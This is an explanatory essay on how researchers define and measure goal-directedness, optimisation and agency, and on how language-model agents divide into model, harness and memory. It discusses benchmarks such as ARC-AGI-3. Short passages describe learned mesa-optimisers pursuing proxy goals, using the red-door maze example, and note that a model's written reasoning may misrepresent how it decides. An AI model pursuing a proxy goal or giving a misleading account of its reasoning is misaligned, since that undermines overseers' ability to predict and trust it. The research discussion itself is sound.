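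The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on tasks with at most five blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task or on the task that combined all the others, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers could not be certain they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower.

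The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not only the tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only job, but did no better than the other models when it had to work out the arrangement first.

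The method assumes that the models understood how the parts fit together, and judging by the logs, they nearly always did. It measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, but a model whose training rewarded short answers might take few measurements because it is also pursuing the goal of a short answer. The models tested are more than a year and a half old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

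*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) offers a cruder measure from games of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. In 946 written plans, Gemini mentioned the final objective 58.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned it in 40% of its plans when it held fewer than 10 territories and in all of them once it held 20 or more. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But nearly all the plans that mentioned it came from Gemini, so the difference may only reflect how well Gemini plays. The measure also misses any objective that a model pursues without writing it down.

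Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. The model could see the whole grid. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Every move was optimal in grids without inner walls, but only 67% were in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as going right.

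A key affected the model's behaviour even when it was useless. When the grid contained a locked door and a key, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games. A test that checked only whether the model reached the goal would not have detected the useless key's effect.

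They also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values just before it started to reason. The classifier identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

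Some of those matches are probably coincidences, because often more than one of the four possible moves is optimal, and a wrong map can make a wrong move look right. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal values. They succeeded only when they changed every layer at once, at the squares' own tokens or just before the answer. So the decoded map fits the model's behaviour, but they haven't yet shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

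## Are agents a special class of optimisation processes?

A marble in a bowl and a courier robot with a parcel both reliably reach their end points from many starting points, so both are optimisation processes in a broad sense. Dovetail's *Optimization* calls an agent a special type of optimisation process, one that is "trying" to make the changes it brings about, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. Altair (2023), in *Draft introduction to optimization*, also treats agents as a subclass of optimisers, and thinks things would be clearer if researchers first agreed on what optimisation is. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* finds that there is still no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel that they know optimisation when they see it.

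### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimisation by how small a target a process hits. The observer has to supply an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline that gives each outcome a probability in the absence of optimisation. If p is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached, then

optimisation power = log₂(1/p)

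and the result is in bits. Suppose the courier robot delivers to a wall of 1,024 parcel lockers, some more convenient for the customer than others, and a parcel placed at random is equally likely to end up in any of them. If the robot uses the best locker, p is 1/1,024 and the optimisation power is 10 bits. If it uses the eighth best, eight lockers are at least as good, so p is 1/128 and the power is 7 bits.

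These figures depend on the ordering and the baseline. If the customer is equally happy with any of the 512 lockers she can reach, putting the parcel in one of them counts for only 1 bit. If a conveyor belt would have taken the parcel to one of the 32 best lockers anyway, choosing the best one counts for 5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the baseline as what we would expect if we didn't act, or if we took some default action.

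A better-informed observer may therefore measure less optimisation. Altair imagines space probes that land on a cloudy planet and roll a long way to the same few places. This seems surprising until we learn that the planet has craters. Similarly, if someone could calculate every move of a chess program and used that forecast as the baseline, they would measure 0 bits of optimisation when the program won. Yudkowsky accepts that whether to describe a system as an optimiser depends partly on what the observer can predict. The description is useful when we can foresee the result but not the steps to it.

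Altair separates how good a state is from how much a process has improved it. If the robot moves a parcel from the eighth-best locker to the best, it adds 10 − 7 = 3 bits, and moving the parcel back would subtract 3. Measuring the improvement suits the study of processes better, because if only the final state counted, half of all parcels placed at random would score at least 1 bit by luck.

Bits also don't measure speed or effort. A robot that tries every locker and one that goes straight to the best both score 10 bits. Dovetail therefore reserves "optimisation power" for optimisation per unit of time, just as power in physics is energy per unit of time. Achieving 10 bits in five seconds would be an optimisation power of 2 bits per second.

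A high score isn't necessarily evidence of an optimiser, because any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits on an ordering that puts that sequence first. Utility functions raise the same problem, since one can be found to fit any behaviour. Yudkowsky replies that assuming a goal is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. One commenter pointed out that even a 10-bit outcome, which is good enough to happen by chance only once in 1,024 times, is evidence against an optimiser if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits.

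*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) makes optimising power an input instead of calculating it from an outcome. It starts with a baseline probability distribution p and a value function g, and defines an optimiser by how it changes the probabilities as its power k increases. At k = 0, nothing changes. As k rises, the expected value never falls, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the most valuable outcomes. Many rules meet these conditions, such as multiplying each probability by e^(kg) and rescaling. For three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 that are equally likely under p, this rule gives an expected value of 1 at k = 0, about 1.58 at k = 1 and about 1.85 at k = 2. The definition doesn't require a model or a search, so it could apply to a slope that balls roll down as well as to a planner.

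### Optimising systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation by where a system goes rather than how unlikely the result is. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both what does the optimising and what changes as a result, and the definition doesn't separate them. Mathematicians would call this a dynamical system with an attractor.

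One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

which moves the guess down the slope of the function (x² − 2)². From a guess of 1, the next value is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the program still works its way back to about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

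This program's basin is smaller than Flint says. He says the first guess can be any number, but from −1 the program converges to the negative square root, and from 100 the first step takes it to about −3,900, after which the guesses grow without limit. This illustrates his other point that every basin has an edge.

A ball in a valley is also an optimising system. The ball reaches the bottom even if someone moves or pushes it on the way, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also adds new weaknesses, since a single wrong bit in the robot's memory could stop the robot from working. Billiard balls don't form an optimising system, because moving one during play changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't an optimising system either, because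 it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint compares optimising systems in three respects:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can recover from, and how large they can be.
- Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides clearly. A tree grows towards its full size and can sprout again from a stump, but no part of it optimises the rest.
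- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

The definition doesn't need a preference ordering, but it still depends on how the observer lists the configurations. If we add ten switches that always turn themselves off, the number of possible starting points rises 1,024-fold while the target set stays the same size. This would misleadingly make the system look like a much stronger optimiser.

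Wentworth objected that the definition also requires change over time. A program could use algebra to find the lowest point of a curve in one step, without a series of guesses that could be disturbed, and it would still seem to be an optimiser. Flint replied that practical methods nearly always work by repeated improvement. That is a good defence of the definition's usefulness, but the definition still excludes the one-step program.

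### Bottle caps and livers

Another natural definition is that a system optimises some quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would stay there without it, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan's liver keeps his bank balance much higher, because he couldn't earn money without it, but it isn't optimising his bank balance.

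In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the definition also leaves out real optimisers. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who seem responsible for what they do although they couldn't have done otherwise. For example, if a second courier would have delivered a parcel had the first failed, the first makes no difference to whether it arrives, even though the first planned the route and drove it.

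Flint excludes the bottle cap because water that gets out has no tendency to return. The capped bottle only stays as it is, like a rock on a beach. He doesn't answer the question about the liver because he thinks it makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. One of Filan's commenters imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that was determined to stay on its bottle. It would stay on despite opponents who could easily remove an ordinary cap, which suggests that robustness accounts for much of the difference.

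Filan wants a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that a programmer could check a program for optimisation without running it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives such a definition, in which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimiser in this sense, but the cap itself is not.

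The same distinction applies to machine learning. A training program searches for settings that make a neural network perform well, so every trained network is a product of optimisation. Only some networks might run searches of their own, and these might search for something other than what they were trained to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it learned to look for red things, it would do perfectly in training, but afterwards it would ignore blue doors and head for other red objects. They similarly note that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people sometimes decide not to have children.

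The definition is useful for predicting what a system will do in new circumstances, but it may be too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he had asked for.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try out candidates, evaluate each one and keep the best, as a program does when it compares 1,000 possible routes on a map. A control process gets only one course of action. A heat-seeking missile adjusts its path as it receives information in flight, but it can't go back and try another path if it misses.

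The difference between selection and control processes affects how we measure them. For a selection process, the possibilities and their scores are usually explicit, so we can compare its choice with a random one. For a control process, we have to imagine what else could have happened, and we often have to infer what the process was aiming at.

A process that can repeat its choices may still be control rather than selection. Someone playing several slot machines can return to any of them, and the odds stay the same. Demski counts this as control because every trial wins or loses real money, whereas a bad candidate in a selection process wastes only the time spent evaluating it.

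A thermostat is a simple control process, and Demski describes a plant as a very complex thermostat. Neither searches, so neither is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A chess program is also a control process, because it has to play each game well at the first attempt, but it chooses each move by selection, searching through many possible continuations.

A chess program with the wrong rules for how bishops move might be excellent at finding the best move in its own model and still lose most real games. One commenter on *Selection vs Control* concluded that a system can search for plans internally without successfully optimising anything in its environment.

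Demski treats the distinction as provisional. He suggests that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, since we can judge a search by its results in the world and a controller by what goes on inside it. This fits the chess program well, because anyone who wanted to improve it would need to analyse it in both ways.

### What agents add

If agents are a subclass of optimisers, they must have something that other optimisers lack, and the obvious candidate is a world model. The courier robot can use one to compare two roads before driving down either, whereas a marble in a bowl doesn't predict where it will roll.

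Agents also use information about their surroundings. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2004 that

reduction in entropy ≤ largest reduction possible without information + I(X; A)

where X is the initial state of the environment, A is the action and I(X; A) is the information they share. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of eight positions on a turntable, and the robot can only choose how far to turn it. Turning it by the same amount every time leaves the parcel's position as uncertain as before. To bring every parcel to the door, the robot has to remove 3 bits of entropy, so its choice must carry 3 bits of information about where the parcel was. If it can see only which half of the turntable the parcel is on, it can remove at most 1 bit. A bowl, by contrast, makes a marble's position predictable without anyone needing information about where the marble started.

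This explains one difference between a bowl and an agent, but the theorem has limits. Suppose the turntable also has a lever that tips any parcel into a bin. A robot that sees nothing can remove all 3 bits of entropy by pulling the lever, so the theorem no longer implies that a robot which brings every parcel to the door has any information. That robot still needs some, because each position requires a different turn. Entropy measures how predictable a result is, not whether it is the right one. The theorem also doesn't show that the information belongs to a model, since a thermostat's switch carries information about the temperature too.

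The third candidate is retargetability, meaning that someone can change the system's goal while leaving the rest of the system alone. Flint thinks this may be close to the idea of an agent. But it isn't enough by itself, because we can also change a thermostat's target with a dial, or make the square-root program look for the square root of 3 by changing one number.

The combination of a model and a changeable goal is more distinctive. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains but not its rule for switching the heater, so it can only take goals that this rule can serve. A courier with a model of the city can be given a completely different goal, such as avoiding noisy streets, and work out new actions for it. This is a good reason to treat agents as a special group, but it doesn't establish that all of them are optimisers.

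### Agents that achieve nothing

Dovetail's *Unsuccessful agents* points out that if agents are structures, we can put one in an environment where it can't optimise anything. The page describes four ways this could happen, which we can illustrate with the courier robot:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent has no input or output | The robot's computer runs in a sealed box |
| It can't observe what matters to its goal | It can move any parcel but can't read the addresses |
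| Its possible models don't fit the environment | It can represent only fixed streets, in a city that changes every night |
| Something works against it | Someone works out where it wants each parcel and moves it elsewhere |

The robot's planner works normally in all four cases, and Dovetail would still call it an agent. To researchers who define agents by their behaviour, an unsuccessful agent might sound like a contradiction. Dovetail treats these cases as exceptions to the otherwise robust generalisation that agents are optimisers.

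Empowerment is one way to measure some of these failures. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines it as the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world some time later. If the robot can reliably put a parcel in any of eight lockers, its empowerment is 3 bits. If its actions do nothing, its empowerment is 0. The paper treats empowerment as a property of the agent and its environment together, and considers how much control an agent gets for each joule of energy. For continuous quantities such as position, empowerment can depend on how finely we measure them.

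Empowerment measures how much a robot can affect the world, which is different from how well it optimises it. It therefore detects the sealed box but not the missing addresses. A robot that can't read the addresses still has 3 bits of control over where each parcel goes, though it picks the right locker only one time in eight. It also has control when an opponent moves every parcel one locker to the right, because the final position depends on what the robot did.

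If we try to save the subclass claim by counting an agent as an optimiser whenever it would succeed in a suitable environment, then a ball on a flat table also counts, because it would roll to the bottom of a valley if we put it in one. To exclude the ball, we would have to require success across a wide range of environments and specify the range. The courier might still qualify, but the claim would no longer be about what the agent is doing now.

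*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* avoids this problem by representing an agent's effect on the world as an optimiser from the start. An agent that achieves nothing has power k = 0. This is convenient for studying what powerful agents would do, but it assumes that agents are optimisers, so it can't be evidence that they are.

### Evolution and gradient descent

Evolution and gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, seem to optimise without being agents. This is consistent with agents being a subclass of optimisers, but it makes the subclass harder to define, because both processes produce much more impressive results than a marble in a bowl.

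Altair counts evolution as an optimiser, although it has no written-down target and is extremely decentralised. Demski counts it as a powerful form of selection, since organisms are the candidates and survival is the evaluation. Hubinger and colleagues also use it as an example of an optimiser, but only as an analogy they don't expect to survive close scrutiny. Read strictly, their definition excludes evolution, because nothing in nature explicitly represents the objective of spreading genes. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* starts from the same definition and warns against relying on evolution as an analogy for the development of AI.

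It is also hard to name evolution's target. A reader of *The ground of optimization* suggested that the target might be any arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. On that account, life settled into one of many possible balances, which happened to include intelligent animals, and evolution didn't optimise for intelligence. The suggestion fits Flint's definition, but it makes evolution look more like a ball coming to rest on bumpy ground than an agent with a purpose.

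Gradient descent has a clear objective, which an engineer can easily change. It is less clear whether gradient descent has a model. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective, which is a kind of prediction. But the prediction covers only the next small step, and the method doesn't compare distant possibilities as a planner does.

### Wholes and parts

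The subclass claim also conflates parts with wholes. An optimising system in Flint's sense is a whole, such as a robot together with the ball and the valley. An agent, such as the robot, is usually only one part of that system, so it isn't a kind of optimising system, just as an engine isn't a kind of car.

Flint avoids this by making "goal-directed agent systems" a subclass of optimising systems. Each member of the subclass is a whole system that contains an agent. But Kenton and colleagues object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Retargetability doesn't help them find an agent's decisions, because a change almost anywhere in a system affects where it ends up. For example, we could redirect a delivery by changing the robot's goal or by closing a road.

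Dovetail distinguishes an "optimising system", whose states move up an ordering, from an "optimiser", a particular region to which we may be able to attribute that movement. In these terms, the claim is that agents are a kind of optimiser, and it applies only where we can attribute the movement to a region.

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) gives a practical reason to separate the two parts. We can then put different agents into the same environment and compare how far up the same ordering each one takes it. One agent can serve as the baseline for the others. For the wall of lockers, a robot that chooses at random could provide a definite baseline for the courier's 10 bits.

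### How the answer depends on what counts as an agent

The answer depends on whether we define agents by behaviour (we can predict them better from a goal than from their mechanism), by structure (they contain the usual parts) or by causal adaptation (they would change their policy if they learned that their actions had different effects). The table applies all three definitions to the same cases. The entries for the tree and evolution are the most debatable.

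| Case | Reaches a target despite disturbance? | Agent by behaviour? | Agent by structure? | Agent by causal adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, for a few kinds of disturbance | No, gravity predicts it just as well | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, together with its heater and room | Borderline | No, it has no world model | Only together with its designer |
| Tree | Yes, for many kinds | Arguably | No, it has no separate model or goal | Probably not in its lifetime |
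| Evolution | Yes, if we can name the target | Arguably | No | Yes, if the organisms it produces count as its actions |
| Chess program that searches | Yes, against most opponents | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone gives it the new rules |
| Agent in a sealed box | No | No, there is nothing to predict | Yes | Yes, if it learns that its actions now have effects |

If we define agents by behaviour, the subclass claim is nearly true by definition, because we can use a goal to predict a system well mainly when the system tends to achieve it. The score MacDermott and colleagues use is always 0 for a goal the system can't affect, so the agent in the box wouldn't count as one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that such a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. If so, the entries in this column could change with the model.

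If we define agents by structure, the answer depends on how we define optimisers. The agent in the box achieves nothing, so it isn't an optimiser by Flint's or Yudkowsky's standard. But it still searches for plans that score well, so it is one by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The claim that agents are a special class of optimisation processes fails only when we define agents by what is inside them and optimisers by what they achieve. Many words for tools and organs also still apply when the thing stops working, as when we call a stopped clock a clock.

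Under the causal definition, some optimisation processes are not agents and some agents are not optimisation processes. The ball optimises without adapting, and the agent in the box would adapt although it optimises nothing. Evolution now counts as an agent, because natural selection would favour different traits if their effects on survival changed. Gradient descent does too, for the same reason. Anyone who finds it odd to call evolution an agent could also require an agent to foresee the effects of its actions, not only respond to them afterwards. That would again require a world model, and whether a system has one can't be determined from whether it reaches its target.

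## Where are the parts and the boundary of a language-model agent?

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex combine a trained language model with ordinary software that lets the model act. Foster describes the model alone as stateless, because it turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. Engineers make an agent by putting the model inside a harness, a program that runs the model repeatedly and adds the result of each step to the next prompt. Most agents also have stored memory, such as a folder of files, and tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

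*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, and gives the harness six jobs. The harness converts raw signals, such as screenshots and error logs, into something the model can read. It chooses what goes into each prompt. It runs the loop, including decisions about when to retry and when to stop. It also carries out the actions the model proposes, stores notes and results, and checks the work against tests and permissions. When an agent contains several models, the harness also decides which one acts at each step.

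### Booking a hotel

Suppose Maya asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel within walking distance of a conference. The company that runs the agent has written a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, telling it to avoid non-refundable rooms. The task might go like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the system prompt, Maya's request, descriptions of the tools, and a note from an earlier trip that she sleeps badly near traffic.
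2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by a line of text that requests a hotel search.
3. The harness reads that line, checks that the agent may use the search tool, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model compares the hotels and requests a booking at a quiet one.
5. The booking site doesn't respond. The harness tries twice more, as its code specifies, and then reports the failure to the model, which chooses another hotel.
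6. The second booking succeeds. The model writes a note that the first site was unreliable, and the harness saves the note and stops.

Maya's request and the system prompt each supply one of the agent's preferences. The note about traffic records a fact about Maya, but it works as a preference for quiet rooms. Training supplies others, such as how much weight the model gives to the company's instructions when they conflict with Maya's.

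The world model is just as scattered. The weights hold general knowledge, such as that hotels on main roads tend to be noisy, while the search results supply today's prices. The tool descriptions specify what the model's actions will do. Even the retry rule reflects a belief that a site which fails once may soon work again, though that belief was the designer's, as with the thermostat.

The model chose the hotels, but the harness decided, without calling the model, to retry the first site. The decision procedure therefore runs partly in the model and partly in the harness.

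| Part | In the weights | In the prompt and memory | In the harness's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Tendencies from training | System prompt, request, note about traffic | Limits that the company has programmed |
| World model | General knowledge of hotels | Tool descriptions, search results, notes | The assumption behind the retry rule |
| Decision procedure | The ability to reason about options | Instructions on how to approach the task | Rules for retrying, stopping and granting permission |

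An engineer can move an item from one column to another. For example, if the company doesn't want to pay more than £150 a night, it can say so in the system prompt. The limit is then weighted along with the rest of the model's input, and the model might exceed it. The company can instead program the harness to block any larger payment, in which case the model's input may not mention the limit. Both methods could produce the same bookings, but the limit works as a preference when it is in the system prompt and as a restriction on the available actions when it is in the harness.

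### Three possible boundaries

As with the courier robot, the agent's observations and actions depend on where we draw the boundary.

| Boundary around | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts | Text |
| The model and harness | Search results, saved notes | Tool calls, new notes |
| The model, harness, memory and tools | Replies from hotel websites | Bookings |

The first boundary, around the model alone, is the easiest to draw because the model is a file of numbers that engineers can move to another harness. But Foster's definition doesn't count a model without memory as an agent. The second boundary separates the system that chooses from the things it uses. The third suits Maya, who cares about the booking but not which component produced it.

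If the agent is the model, the retry rule is part of the environment under Sutton and Barto's control test, because the model can't change the rule. The test doesn't settle whether the saved notes belong to the agent or the environment, just as it didn't settle this for Otto's notebook.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) is about the boundary between the model and the harness. This boundary runs through the agent's own control system, unlike the Cartesian boundary around AIXI. The learned model writes plans and tool calls, and the harness, an engineered program, turns them into actions. The two communicate only through text in a format that the harness can read. This changes the debate about extended minds, because memory and part of action selection lie outside the model, along with aids such as notebooks. The model can't do anything in the world without its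 harness, whereas Otto could still walk and talk without his notebook.

The split has advantages. Human writing records how people divided up tasks and corrected their mistakes, so a model that has learned from it starts with knowledge that would be hard to gain by trial and error. Engineers can also log the text that crosses the split, restrict the tools, and leave calculations to reliable software.

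One disadvantage is what the paper calls the symbol bottleneck. If the model has only fairly high confidence that a hotel is quiet, the harness can't take this into account unless the model's output states the uncertainty. Likewise, the model can't take into account how many retries remain unless the harness writes the number into the prompt. The model's written reasoning can also mislead readers, because it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

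Another disadvantage is that small changes to the harness, such as a prompt's layout, a tool's description or the memory's format, can change what the agent does even when the meaning stays the same. A model may therefore seem less capable than it is until someone fixes a minor fault in the harness. The paper describes this as a safety risk because it makes the effects of an update harder to predict.

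A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers then adapt it for control. Brains developed in the opposite order, and according to the paper, prediction evolved in animals because it improved control. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright and breathing, and newer circuits adjust the older ones instead of replacing them. Each layer has its own internal state and its own way of learning, and dense connections link the layers continuously.

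This contrast is partly a matter of degree. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot pan without waiting for a signal from the cortex, much as the harness retries a booking without calling the model. A clearer difference is that a brain's circuits adjust to the results of their actions, while an ordinary retry rule stays the same however often it fails. Even this difference is shrinking. Guo and colleagues describe systems that search automatically for better harness rules.

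The paper compares Cartesian agents with bounded services and integrated agents. Bounded services, such as Bengio and colleagues' proposed Scientist AI, advise or check while people keep the authority to act. These services can still cause harm if their advice is bad or people stop questioning it. Integrated agents learn more of the control themselves, including when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from mistakes. They may cope better with disturbances, but outsiders have fewer places to inspect or block them.

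The paper predicts that agents will become more integrated. When developers train a model on whole tasks with tools, the model can learn rules for stopping or retrying that used to be in the harness. The text interface may stay the same, so a diagram of the components won't necessarily show which one is in control.

### The same model in different harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, show how much the harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

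The *Results* table from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model achieved this with a harness adapted to its developer's models and scored 70.3% with the standard one. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

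ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has a more detailed comparison for the previous version of the model, which ARC Prize tested at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

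The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. The model did better at the lowest reasoning effort with the adapted harness than at the highest with the standard one. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort level.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done poorly. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

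Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 95.35% from GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games without changing its weights. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at maximum reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raised the overall score somewhat. But the 13.3% score was also at maximum effort, so the reruns are unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two scores.

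### A world model in a folder

Some of these agents store much of their information about a game outside the weights. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

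These files come close to the separate world model and search process that Wentworth looks for inside a system. They are easier to study than the plans in the Sokoban network because anyone can read them. But the ability to write them is in the weights. If someone deleted the files, the agent would lose its model of that maze but could probably build another.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns the test games only through its prompts and files. The files store confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. In one version, the system switched to different model weights after six hours. This replaced the whole agent if the agent is just the model, but only one of its parts if the agent also includes the harness and the files.

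### Which system do the scores measure?

OpenAI concludes that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation. ARC-AGI-3 can't, because a model needs some harness to make a move. The 70.3% score, like the 100% score, therefore measures a model and a harness together.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds of fairness. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, it replied to OpenAI that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. But the same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes it takes away something they have learned to use. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses, and the ranking depends on which one we choose:

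| Model | Adapted harness | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

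GPT-6 Astra's best scores with the two harnesses differed by 37 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra's differed by 30. The score with the adapted harness had almost no room to rise, so any improvement with the standard harness would have narrowed the gap. The smaller gap is therefore not clear evidence that the newer model depends less on its harness, which the Cartesian cut paper would predict for a more integrated agent.

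The right boundary depends on the question. A company choosing an agent to deploy needs the score for the model and harness it will use together. A researcher who wants to know what the weights contribute should hold the harness fixed, and preferably repeat the comparison with several harnesses. For a comparison with people, the adapted harness seems fairer than the standard one, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats results with those tools as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

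### Ability and preferences

A higher score with a different harness isn't evidence that an agent has different preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it could remember its reasoning, and that memory is enough to explain the improvement without supposing that it wanted to win more. Its wasted moves don't show that it was indifferent to efficiency either, because nobody told it how the benchmark calculates the score. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness could also give a different result in a different harness.

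Two agents with the same score could also have different preferences. For example, one extra line in a system prompt might change which hotels an agent favours without affecting how well it plays puzzle games.

The Cartesian cut paper counts a model as aligned only if it has taken on the intended goals so thoroughly that they hold across different prompts and harnesses. It classes permissions and monitoring as safety engineering, which can prevent harm without changing what the model is trying to achieve. To test for alignment in this sense, researchers could keep the weights fixed, vary the harness, and see whether the agent still makes the same choices between outcomes. They would also have to remove any limits that force the choice. If the harness blocks every payment above £150, Maya's agent will never book a more expensive room, and researchers can't tell whether the model would book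 one without the block.
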